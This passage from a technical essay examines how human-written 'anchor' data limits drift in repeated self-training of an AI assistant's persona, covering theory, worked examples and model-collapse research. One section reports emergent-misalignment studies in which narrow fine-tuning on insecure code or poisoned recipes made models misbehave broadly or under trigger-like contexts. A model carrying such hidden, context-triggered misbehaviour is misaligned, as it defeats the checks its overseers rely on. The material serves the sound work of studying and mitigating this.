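p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × H_t(x)

where H_t(x) is K times the chance that x wins against K − 1 random texts from the same model. A text that wins more than its fair share has an H above 1 and becomes more common. H never exceeds K, because a text can do no better than win every group it appears in.

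Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × (variance of e^r) / (largest value of e^r)

The reward therefore keeps rising as long as some texts score higher than others. Since the reward has a ceiling, its variance must shrink to zero. In the limit, the model writes only the texts with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as the initial model did. If answers that open with a compliment always score slightly higher than the same answers without one, every answer will eventually open with a compliment.

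When K is very large, the result matches reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. As in DPO, β sets the strength of the penalty. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of selection and retraining are equivalent to one run with β = 1/t, so the penalty weakens with every round even if the settings stay the same.

Adding a second judge does not restore the variety. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a loop in which the developer selects text first and the public then selects from what the new model writes. If the two share some favorites, the loop converges on those texts alone. If they share none, the developer's preferences determine which texts survive, and the public only chooses among them. A character loop has the same structure if a judge model picks the training answers and user ratings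 filter them again, so a habit that scores well with both is reinforced twice per round.

### How an anchor bounds the drift

Ferbach and colleagues then add the reference data. They write λ for the ratio of selected to reference data, so the anchor share is a = 1/(1 + λ), and each round becomes

p_{t+1}(x) = a × p_ref(x) + (1 − a) × p_t(x) × H_t(x)

They assume that the loop starts from the reference distribution. The average reward still ends up above its starting level, so the anchor does not cancel what selection was meant to achieve. But if λ is below 1/(K − 1), the drift has a limit in every round:

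KL divergence from the reference ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1))

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p/q) over texts that the current model writes, where p is a text's probability under the current model and q is its probability under the reference. It is zero when the current model and the reference are identical.

The proof also gives a more useful result, a limit on how much more likely any text can become than under the reference. Suppose that no text is currently more than M times as likely as under the reference. Selection can multiply a text's probability by at most K, so after mixing, the ratio is at most a + (1 − a)KM. If (1 − a)K is below 1, mixing shrinks the inherited excess in each round by more than selection can enlarge it, and the ratio never exceeds 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)). This limit applies to every text, and therefore to any tic. With two candidates and a 60% anchor,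 no tic can become more than three times as common as in the reference.

The condition on λ requires an anchor share above (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two candidates, 75% for four and 87.5% for eight. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) extended the analysis to judges who disagree with one another in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*. They prove that the loop settles at the same end point from any starting model if the anchor share is above this threshold, but leave open whether it always settles below it.

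They also examine what happens when the judge's scores change slightly, as can happen when one judge model replaces another. Without an anchor, an arbitrarily small change can move the loop to an end point that shares no texts with the old one. An anchor above (K − 1)/K keeps the effect in proportion to the change in scores. For two candidates and a 60% anchor, their bound implies that changing every reward by up to 0.1 moves the rate of any tic by at most ten percentage points.

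Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, their image generator produced 50,000 pictures, and selection kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an airplane, the generator produced almost only airplanes after ten rounds. They then rewarded confidence in any class. The class proportions still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When reference data made up two-thirds of the mix, the proportions stayed roughly even, while the average reward rose and then leveled off.

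This experiment used images, so it doesn't establish the right share for text. The any-class result has a counterpart in character training, where a judge that scores only helpfulness can still favor a tic that happens to accompany helpful answers. The run also suggests that the theorem requires a larger anchor share than necessary. If each surviving image was the winner in a group of 20, the theorem would have required an anchor share above 95%.

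### A worked example with one tic

The following example is original arithmetic, not a published result. It follows a single tic and ignores everything else about the texts.

Suppose a tic appears in 2% of the texts from both the anchor and the initial model. The judge compares texts two at a time, and a text with the tic beats one without it 60% of the time. Let q be the tic's current rate. Both texts have the tic with probability q², and exactly one has it with probability 2q(1 − q). The rate among the winners is therefore

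q² + 0.6 × 2q(1 − q) = q(1.2 − 0.2q)

With anchor share a, the next model's rate is

0.02a + (1 − a) × q(1.2 − 0.2q)

Repeating this calculation gives the following rates.

| Anchor share | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Settles near |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.4% | 11% | 46% | 100% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 6.8% | 15% | 47% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

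After three rounds, the four loops are within one percentage point of each other, so a short trial would give a developer little reason to prefer a 20% anchor to none, even though those two loops end at 7.7% and 100% respectively. The 10% anchor is also less useful than it looks at round 10, because it mostly delays the growth. That delay may be enough for a developer who plans only a few rounds.

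The large gap between 10% and 20% has a simple explanation. While the tic is rare, 0.2q is negligible and selection multiplies the rate by about 1.2. Mixing then multiplies it by 1 − a. The tic compounds if the product of the two is above 1, so the approximate threshold is

(1 − a) × 1.2 = 1, or a = 1/6

If the human-written anchor makes up less than one-sixth of the training data, the tic spreads until most of the text it competes with also contains it. With a larger share, growth dies out and the rate settles at a modest multiple of the anchor's own rate. The change is gradual. At exactly one-sixth, the tic settles at 14%, which few developers would accept, so a sensible share is well above the threshold.

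### How the threshold moves with selection

A stronger preference or a larger group of candidates raises the threshold. Let W be the odds that a text with the tic beats one without it, so that a 60% win rate gives W = 1.5. While the tic is rare, nearly all the rival texts lack it, and H = KW/(W + K − 1). Setting (1 − a)H equal to 1 gives

threshold share = ((K − 1)/K) × (1 − 1/W)

| Win rate against a text without the tic | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
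| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 9% | 14% | 16% |
| 60% | 17% | 25% | 29% |
| 70% | 29% | 43% | 50% |
| 80% | 38% | 56% | 66% |
| 90% | 44% | 67% | 78% |
| Always wins | 50% | 75% | 88% |

The bottom row is the share that Ferbach and colleagues' theorem requires. The theorem has to cover every possible habit, including one that never loses, while the other rows assume that someone has measured how often a particular tic wins. This difference in assumptions explains most of the gap between the theorem and the example. With two candidates and a 50% anchor, the theorem gives no bound, but the tic in the example settles at 2.5%. With a 60% anchor, the theorem allows the tic to triple to 6%, but it settles at 2.3%.

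The table also shows that increasing the number of candidates in best-of-many sampling from two to eight to get better answers raises the threshold for a tic with a 60% win rate from 17% to 29%. Using two judges in succession has a similar effect. If each compares two texts and gives the tic a 60% win rate, together they multiply a rare tic's frequency by about 1.44 per round, and the threshold becomes 31%.

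To apply the formula, a developer needs the tic's win rate under the judge that the loop will use. The developer can measure this directly by collecting pairs of answers to the same prompt in which only one answer has the tic, and counting how often that answer wins. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about five percentage points. A measured win rate of 60% could then mean a true rate between 55% and 65%, which puts the threshold with two candidates between 9% and 23%. It is safer to use the upper end of that range.

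### Human text or samples from the initial model

The reference in Ferbach and colleagues' theory can be either real data or samples from the initial model, so it does not have to be human-written. The same bound applies to both. Samples from the initial model are easy to generate and already have the right format and voice. But the bound measures distance from the reference, so using them as the reference preserves the initial model's quirks.

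Suppose the initial model uses a tic in 10% of its texts and people use it in 2%, with the same 60% win rate. With a 50% anchor of the model's own early samples, the rate settles at about 12%. With the same amount of human text instead, it settles at 2.5%. These final rates depend only on the anchor, its share and the judge, not on the starting model.

In this model, a human anchor also reduces character traits that the developer wants, by the same process that removes tics. Suppose a playful manner appears in 90% of the initial model's answers and 5% of the human text, and the judge prefers it 60% of the time. With a 20% human anchor, playfulness falls to about 30% after ten rounds and eventually to 15%. With a 20% anchor of early samples, it settles at 94%.

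A developer can offset the loss by telling the model to show the trait whenever it writes training data, as Maiya and colleagues do. If every self-written text then shows the trait, a training mix that is 20% human-written will have it in 81% of its texts. But the same instruction could also strengthen tics that come with the trait.

### Amplification without a judge

A loop can also drift because training or text generation distorts the data slightly. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied this case. In each round, m new examples with human-written labels or text and k with the model's own output join a growing dataset. Let δ be the most that a newly trained model's bias can differ from the bias in its training data. Their theorem limits the total amplification, over any number of rounds, to

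((m + k)/m) × δ

Suppose a loop replaces its data each round, and a fraction a of the new data is human-written. Each new model carries over (1 − a) times the last model's excess bias, and training adds at most δ. The excess can therefore grow to at most δ/a, the level at which the amount added each round equals the amount removed. If 20% of the data is human-written, the limit is five times the error of a single round, and if half is, the limit is twice that error.

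The push in each round has a fixed maximum instead of growing in proportion to the habit, so there is no threshold here. The same formula can include selection as part of δ. A 60% win rate raises a tic's rate by at most five percentage points in one round, and this maximum occurs when half of the texts have the tic. The rate in the selected text can then exceed the anchor's by at most 50, 25 and 10 points for anchor shares of 10%, 20% and 50%. The actual gaps in the worked example are about 50, 7 and 1 points, so the bound is tight for a weak anchor but far too high for a strong one.

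Taori and Hashimoto also tested the bound on three tasks, restarting training in every round. In an image task where half of the pictures were dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by 0.8 points when 20% of new labels were human and by 0.3 points when half were. In a task of labeling people in photographs of activities, the first model labeled 90% of people as female in activities where about 70% were. With a δ of 20 points, the bound soon passed 100% and was useless. After 16 rounds, the model labeled 97% of people in these activities as female with 20% human labels and 95% with half, because human data makes little difference if each training run reintroduces a large error.

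The third task, which tracked quotation marks, comes closest to measuring a verbal tic. GPT-2 completed sentences from a collection of web text, and 80% of the new completions in each round were its own. When it drew words at random from the more likely options, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it used beam search, which looks for the single most probable completion, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 and exceeded the estimated bound. The human share was the same in both loops, so a developer should check how the text is sampled before buying more human writing. Training five times as long lowered the beam-search average to 0.8, but the model overfitted and became far worse at predicting new text.

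### Theories of the best mixing ratio

Several recent papers calculate optimal shares of human data that are much higher than one-sixth. These papers describe loops with no selection step and measure how accurately the final model recovers the original data distribution or predicts new data.

He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, considered a loop that receives fresh real data every round. If k is the ratio of real to synthetic examples, the best weight on the real data is

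(√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2

When there are equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight on the real data is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Pooling the two datasets always gives the real data too little weight. For example, when real examples make up 20% of the total, they should get 39% of the weight. In *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025), Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur found the same 0.618 for linear models with more parameters than data points. With ridge regression, a common form of regularization, the best weight on real data was at least one-half. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) puts the best weight on synthetic data close to zero.

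These numbers are poor targets for character training because they are all based on how well a model matches the real data, whereas a character loop is meant to produce an assistant that differs from its human-written data in chosen ways. As He and colleagues point out, though, a dataset's weight in training need not equal its share of the examples, and this applies to character training too. The anchor share in Ferbach and colleagues' equation is also a weight, so a developer with little suitable human text can count each example of it more heavily.

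Another result concerns how the number of rounds matters. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, bound the error of a model trained in such a loop. With a constant real share a, the part of their bound that accumulates over i rounds is proportional to

(1 − (1 − a)^i) / a

Without real data, this factor grows by one per round and reaches 10 after ten rounds. With a 10% share of real data, it still reaches 6.5 in that time, while a 50% share holds it at 2. For a real-data share of a, the limit is 1/a, as in Taori and Hashimoto's bound. Two quite different analyses therefore suggest that a small share of real data mainly delays drift.

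These calculations assume that the developer knows which text is human-written. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) developed a theory of groups of models that train on one another's output and tested it on simple synthetic data and CIFAR-10. They found that the amount of synthetic data a model can safely use depends on the whole network and falls as the models become more sensitive to each other's output. If an anchor scraped from the web contains answers from other chatbots, the true share of human text is lower than labeled, and the anchor can reintroduce a tic that several models share.

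### Where the assumptions fail

The calculations assume that each new model reproduces its training mix perfectly, but real training can strengthen or weaken a trait. GPT-2 with beam search exaggerated a habit in its data, while restarted models in Roe and colleagues' experiments often lost their implanted traits. Chance also matters when datasets are small. If a round uses 50 texts and a tic has a 2% rate, there is a 36% probability that no text contains it.

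They also assume that the judge's preferences stay fixed. This is doubtful if the model being trained also ranks its own answers, since training on a tic may make the model score it more highly. A 20% anchor limits a tic with a 60% win rate to 7.7%, but the tic can reach 41% if the win rate rises to 70%. The win rate can also fall if human judges tire of a phrase they see everywhere. The developer should therefore measure it again every few rounds.

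The most serious gap for character training is that the theory treats texts as separate items and does not model how training on one kind of prompt changes answers to another. Zhao and colleagues extend their results to prompted models by applying them to each prompt separately. Under that reading, an anchor of encyclopedia-style answers has a share of zero in casual conversation, however large it is overall. In practice, human answers in one setting probably influence the model's answers in others to some extent, but tics also spread between settings, as OpenAI's goblins did from a single persona. An average share across the whole dataset can therefore hide a context with little or no human-written text, so a developer should calculate the share separately for each broad type of prompt.

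The equations describe supervised training on the winning texts. Continual DPO also pushes the model away from rejected answers, which the equations leave out, so the one-sixth threshold is not an estimate of how much human text would have stopped the growth that Roe and colleagues saw.

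## Choosing the human-written text and its effect on character

Tweets, encyclopedia entries and patient answers to strangers' questions are very different kinds of writing, but the calculations above treat all human-written text as interchangeable. The best evidence that the choice of text matters comes from *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* by Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), who ran more than 1,600 training loops on text from Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia.

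The researchers started each loop by fine-tuning a base model on 8,000 human-written posts. They then added 4,000 posts to a pool, some generated by the model and the rest new human posts. In each later round, they trained a new, untouched base model on 4,000 posts from the pool, then added that model's posts and more new human ones. Each new model came from a set of four with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Each loop ran for 20 rounds, and the pool kept all earlier data.

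The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to score 250 generated texts for quality, and they also measured the texts' semantic diversity, or how much they differ in meaning. Neither score measures a persona trait, so the results show how human text affects drift in general.

On the larger of two Twitter datasets, quality and diversity hardly changed when about 94% of the posts added in each round were human-written and the rest were model-written. They fell somewhat when the human-written share was 87.5% and further when it was 75%. The decline leveled off at 50%, so a 50% share worked no better than a smaller one.

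These shares are far higher than those in the worked example, even though no judge favored any of the texts. Part of the difference may come from the sampling settings, which excluded any word less than one-fifth as likely as the most likely one. Each round therefore probably lost some unusual wording.

Other text gave different results. One Reddit collection lost both quality and diversity, while posts from 50 high-quality forums and tweets by US senators lost little. On Wikipedia paragraphs, the largest losses came at intermediate shares of model-written text. Kovač and colleagues suspect that models learn more readily from text that resembles what they already tend to write. With an even mix, a model would then learn little from the human half, so it would have fewer useful examples. A toy simulation built on this assumption reproduced the pattern, but they did not test the explanation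 on language models.

### Properties that predicted less degradation

To find out which human text protects a loop, the researchers divided four of the datasets into 200 clusters each. They ran two loops on every cluster, one with one-eighth model-written text and one with one-quarter, for a total of 1,600 loops. They used regression to relate six properties of the human text to the losses after 20 rounds.

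Lexical diversity, or variety of wording, was the most consistent predictor of degradation. It was significant in 11 of 18 results, and in all 11, more varied wording predicted greater degradation. Higher-quality text predicted smaller losses of both quality and diversity. Text on more varied subjects predicted a smaller loss of quality, but across all the data it had almost no effect on the loss of diversity. Longer texts predicted a greater loss of quality.

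A developer could take this as advice to collect well-written text on many subjects in fairly plain wording. The advice about plain wording depends on how Kovač and colleagues measured lexical diversity. They describe their measure as self-BLEU, a score that normally rises when texts repeat one another's phrases, so the finding holds as stated only if they reversed the scale. Anyone who wants to choose an anchor this way should check the researchers' code first.

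The clusters also differed in ways that the six properties don't capture, so these findings are correlations. The researchers directly varied only quality. Among tweets, the best-rated text kept its quality until the model-written share reached one-quarter, while lower-rated text had already lost quality at one-eighth. On Reddit, the rating made no clear difference.

### An anchor helps mainly with its own kind of text

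In another 200 loops, each model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter text and wrote all three on request. The researchers found 21 significant links between a property of the human text and a later loss. Of these, 18 were among the 36 possible links within one kind of text. The other 3 were among the 72 possible links from one kind of text to another, where chance alone would produce three or four at the usual 5% significance level.

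For a character loop, this is a good reason to match the anchor to the kind of text in which the trait or tic appears. If a tic shows up when a model comforts people, for example, the anchor would be human replies to people in distress. The separation between kinds of text may be weaker in a chat assistant, because Kovač and colleagues named the kind of text in every request, whereas a conversation can move from a coding question to a personal one without that cue.

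### Political lean moved despite the human text

Kovač and colleagues also tracked political lean, which is closer to a persona trait than quality is. They built five sets of senators' tweets, with the left-wing share ranging from 0% to 100%, and ran loops on each. The Llama judge then rated the generated tweets on a scale from radical left to radical right.

Strong left and right leanings softened. A moderate left lean grew, and a moderate right lean turned into a left one. Over the rounds, neutral tweets replaced the most partisan ones, though nearly all tweets were still about politics.

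All four movements are consistent with drift toward a single point somewhat left of center, the kind of resting point that the theory of iterated learning predicts. Where that point lies presumably depends on the base model, since GPT-2 drifted to the right in Wang and colleagues' study.

Human data does not guarantee that a trait will stay at its original level. It is worth measuring the trait in both the anchor and the original model before relying on the anchor, because the trait is likely to settle between those two levels during the loop unless a judge pushes it elsewhere.

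### Checking the anchor for AI-written text

Web text is no longer reliably human-written. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share had grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. It was lower on government and university sites, and ranged from 11.6% on the most central sites in the web's network of links to 27.5% on the least central.

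The easiest safeguard against model-written text is a cutoff date. For their larger Twitter dataset, Kovač and colleagues discarded everything after June 2020, when GPT-3 came out. Older text doesn't cover recent topics, so an anchor for questions about current software would need something newer.

A developer can use a detector on newer text, but how often it errs depends on the source. Visokay and colleagues found that the detector Open Pangram wrongly flagged fewer pages than Binoculars did on government and university sites, but more on .com sites. They estimated these errors partly by running the detectors on pages from before 2022. A developer can do the same with old text of the same kind as the anchor.

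Developers can also use a detector of machine-generated text to adjust how often each text appears in training. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained a detector and used its confidence to resample a dataset of human and machine-generated text, so that likely human text appeared more often. This prevented collapse in GPT-2 and SmolLM2 and improved their performance when the data contained enough human text. The researchers measured word prediction and the quality and diversity of the output, but not persona traits.

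If the aim is to limit a known tic, the tic's rate in the anchor matters more than who wrote the text. In the worked example, a 50% human anchor kept a tic at 2.5%. If chatbots that use the same phrase in 10% of their texts had written 24% of that anchor, the tic would settle at about 4.8%. Counting the phrase in the anchor would reveal its higher rate there without a detector for AI-written text.

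### What ordinary data does to a narrow trait

The closest evidence on how ordinary data affects a persona comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful examples, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Several teams have tried to prevent this by mixing ordinary data into the training. Their experiments cover a single training run rather than a self-training loop. Models also wrote most of the ordinary answers, so the experiments test the effect of diluting the harmful data more than the effect of human authorship.

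In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers in four fields. In one version, they added 5% harmless answers from a general, mostly synthetic dataset. In another, they used prompts from the same dataset with answers from the original model. In the table, the number before the slash is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, and the number after it is the percentage for questions from the field used in training.

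| Field | Nothing added | 5% general answers | 5% original model's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.6 / 51.7 | 0.7 / 54.1 |
| Legal | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 | 1.3 / 22.5 |
| Medical | 19.8 / 51.7 | 4.4 / 52.0 | 4.9 / 52.2 |
| Security | 26.3 / 16.8 | 1.4 / 17.2 | 0.6 / 17.7 |

The general answers cut broad misbehavior by 78% to 95% but barely changed the trained behavior. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is the same in all four fields. If ordinary data affects tics the same way, it will stop a tic from spreading to new contexts without removing it from the contexts where the model learned it.

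The broad trait may also remain. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. But it gave them 8.7% of the time when a question mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% of the time when a question about making quick money mentioned the maritime industry.

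The same team mixed insecure code with ordinary chat, which paired human-written prompts with GPT-4.1 answers. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But with a system prompt requiring answers formatted as Python strings, the rate was 25.0% with 90% insecure code and still 22.3% with 20%. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were 43.3% and 31.2%. Adding a lot of ordinary chat did little to reduce misalignment in contexts that resembled the harmful data.

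This is a serious problem for a character loop, because the prompts that generate the training data are such a context. Suppose a model picks up a tic while writing diary entries and letters to its earlier self, and the developer adds ordinary chat as an anchor. The tic could disappear from everyday conversation, and from any test that uses everyday questions, but keep growing in the diary entries that train the next model. The developer should count tics in the raw generated data as well as in ordinary answers, and the anchor should include answers to the same kinds of prompts that the loop uses.

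Training on harmless data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. Dubiński and colleagues took models already trained on insecure code and fine-tuned them on 10,000 ordinary chat examples. With the coding prompt, GPT-4o's rate fell to 0.41%, though that was still about ten times its rate on standard questions. Finishing training on ordinary data could suppress a tic in a similar way, but it might also weaken the intended character.

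*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two kinds of corrective data for a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the model's misalignment to 0.1%, and training on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. By the end of this training, the model trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice. Correct data from a different field therefore removed most of the broader misalignment but left more of the original behavior in place.

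Some evidence suggests that traits spread beyond the context they were trained in. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) tested five models and found that the rate at which a persona appeared on the training topics often rose in a regular way with its rate on other topics. A developer can check an anchor's effect by measuring both rates before and after adding it. If only the rate on other topics falls, the anchor has confined the trait to the training topics instead of weakening it.

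Confinement is more likely when the anchor looks different from the character data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced several surprising behaviors to accidental links in training data, such as those between a format and a type of task. If every human answer is a long forum post and every self-written one is a short chat message, a model can learn to switch voices based on the format. Adding examples that broke such a link reduced the unwanted behavior. For a character loop, that means giving the human and self-written texts similar prompts, lengths and layouts.

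### Human answers, human prompts or web text

Human-written answers are the only anchor that can correct a habit the original model already had, but they can also make a model less coherent. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on several sets of harmless human-written answers, code and math solutions. After 5 to 10 training steps, the model began to give garbled answers, some of them mildly harmful. A version trained on ordinary Python functions gave incoherent answers 8% of the time and misaligned ones 2% of the time. Both problems shrank when GPT-4o minimally edited the human text before training. The researchers suspect that training a model on text unlike its own causes these problems.

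Harmless human text also amplified an existing flaw in one model. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to comply with every request gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. Fine-tuning it on benign human datasets raised the rate to as much as three times that level, and the bad answers were mostly of the same types as before. The researchers did not establish why. These runs used no self-written data, so an anchor of 20% might have a much smaller effect. A developer should still measure known flaws before and after adding one.

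Taking only the prompts from people, and the answers from the original model, avoids much of this trouble. In experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, adding more of the general answers made the model less coherent, but adding more of the original model's answers did not. The original model's answers should also be enough to restrain a habit that appeared during the loop.

The content of the model's own text may matter too. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared ordinary instruction data with a model's reports about itself, using shares from 1% to 33%, and found that the self-reports reduced misalignment more. An anchor of self-descriptions written before the loop began might therefore protect a character better than ordinary answers, although the experiment did not involve repeated rounds.

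General web text is easy to get in large quantities. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) taught small models false facts from 40,000 synthetic documents and mixed in text from C4, a large web collection. Narrow training normally leaves a bias in a model's internal activity, even on unrelated text. Adding one web document for every ten synthetic ones reduced this bias substantially, but the models also learned the intended facts less well. This loss was marked in Llama 3.2 1B and much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. The study did not measure tics in chat answers, and web text is probably too different in form from those answers to reduce the tics much.

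| Anchor | Best use | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human prompts and answers | Habits that the original model already had | Can reduce coherence and dilute the intended voice |
| Human prompts, original model's answers | Habits that appeared during the loop | Preserves the original model's quirks |
| Human prompts, answers in character | Covering more situations | Does not restrain tics in the answers |
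| General web text | Keeping the training topic out of unrelated text | Can weaken what the model is meant to learn |

Kaczér and colleagues offer a way to choose among candidate texts when a developer has more than the anchor needs. They ranked harmless answers by how much worse misaligned models predicted them than the aligned model did, then removed refusals, which had taken up much of the top of the ranking. Answers chosen this way cut general misalignment by about 94% on average and kept the model's output more coherent than randomly selected answers did. A developer could similarly rank human-written answers by how much worse the latest model predicts them than the original model does, but nobody has tested whether this would identify the texts that best counter a tic.

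### The cost to the intended character

Human authors write in many voices, none of which is the assistant's. If prompts don't indicate which voice to use, a 20% anchor of plain answers could make roughly one answer in five plain, and the character would vary from one sample to the next. If prompts do indicate the voice, the model may keep the character only for prompts that resemble the character data. Ordinary data is useful against misalignment because it confines the misaligned behavior to certain prompts, but the same confinement would be a fault here because a persona trait such as warmth is supposed to appear everywhere.

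The best evidence on an intended persona comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* by Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026). They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of ordinary text and added short first-person reflections to about 10% of the documents. The reflections expressed the values in a constitution and made up only about 0.55% of the tokens. Even so, after post-training, these models chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than models trained without the reflections. An intended persona can therefore survive when most of the training data is other people's writing.

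Two features of that experiment limit what it implies for an anchor. First, a special marker preceded every reflection, so the model could always distinguish the assistant from other authors. Second, most of the improvement in the dilemmas disappeared when the researchers kept the post-training prompts but replaced the answers expressing the persona with the original answers from the source datasets. This suggests that answers in another voice can weaken a persona, although those datasets are not a sample of human writing.

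A developer could use the marker to label every human-written text in the anchor, which would protect the character by keeping the model from mistaking that text for the assistant's voice. But the more clearly the model separates the two voices, the less the human text can correct the assistant's writing. The model might keep its tics in the assistant's voice and write plainly only when it sees the label.

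Later training can also weaken a persona. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the models followed the constitution less well and made riskier choices. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples (5%) from the earlier post-training data restored most of what the models had lost. A small amount of text in the intended voice may therefore offset a much larger amount of unrelated text, at least for values. The persona's manner of writing could be more fragile, but Minder and colleagues did not measure it.

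### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have added human-written answers to repeated character training and measured the effect on the persona. The materials for such a study already exist. Maiya and colleagues released their code and data, and the LIMA dataset, which they used only for its prompts, also contains human-written answers. Roe and colleagues have a procedure for measuring traits over many rounds.

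A useful experiment would repeat the self-writing stage for at least ten restarted rounds, with a few personas and several random seeds. It would compare loops without an anchor to loops in which 20% or 50% of the data is human answers, the original model's answers to the same prompts, or web text from before 2020. Every loop should use the same number of self-written texts, because training on fewer of them could itself weaken the character. Since Roe and colleagues saw traits fade in most restarted loops, the experiment should also include a judge that slightly favors a known tic, so that there is some growth for the anchor to limit.

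The researchers would need to measure the intended trait and the tic separately on three kinds of prompts: those that generate the self-written data, those in the anchor, and new ones unlike either. They should also repeat the test in which users tell the model to stop role-playing, and track coherence.

An anchor is worth using only if it reduces the tic much more than the trait. If a 20% anchor halves both, the developer could probably get the same result more easily by training less on the self-written text.

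## Keeping earlier rounds of data instead of replacing them

Human-written answers can weaken a character because people don't write in the assistant's voice. Text from earlier rounds mostly avoids this problem because an earlier version of the same assistant wrote it. It also costs almost nothing to store. In the accumulate regime, each new model trains on all the batches produced so far, which keeps random errors from building up over many rounds. A tic that the judge scores highly still spreads, but far more slowly than in the replace regime, where each new batch replaces the previous one.

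### What model collapse means

The case for keeping earlier rounds of data comes from research on model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which model-generated data pollute the next generation's training set. In early collapse, a model loses the rare parts of the original distribution, and by late collapse it has converged to a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with much less variety.

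If each round's data replaces the last, the limited size of each batch is enough to cause collapse. Suppose a model perfectly copies the phrase frequencies in each finite batch. A phrase missing from one batch can never return, so after enough rounds only one phrase remains. Each phrase's chance of being the one left equals its original frequency. If nothing selects for or against a tic that appears in 2% of texts, it therefore has a 2% chance of taking over and otherwise dies out.

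This kind of drift is slow. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a critique of collapse research, that the expected number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the batch size. With 1,000 texts per round, a standard approximation from population genetics gives an average of about 200 rounds before the 2% tic either disappears or spreads to every text.

Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and then on its own continuations. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance declined only slightly. Penalizing repetition during generation doubled perplexity, and later models did even worse. The model generated text with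 beam search, which also exaggerated GPT-2's use of quotation marks in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment, so beam search may explain some of the repetition.

### Why accumulated errors stay bounded

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares keeping earlier data to replacing it in linear regression, where the error can be calculated exactly. The original data consist of T examples, each with d input numbers and a label, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from these examples. It then labels the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, and the next model learns from those labels.

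Under replacement, each model inherits all of its predecessor's error and adds an equal amount of its own. After n models, the expected test error is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

Under accumulation, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the pool when it arrives, so its noise shifts the estimated weights by only 1/i as much. Test error depends on the square of that shift, which gives

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

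The sum in parentheses never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are.

Training on more data explains only part of this advantage. Suppose the developer discards all the old data but has the latest model write i times as much in round i, so that the training set is as large as the accumulated pool would be. The larger batch averages out some of the noise, reducing the new error in round i to 1/i of what it would otherwise be. But each model still inherits all the earlier error, so the total after n rounds is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. This sum grows slowly but without limit, roughly as the logarithm of n.

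The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Models trained | Replace | Replace with growing batches | Accumulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

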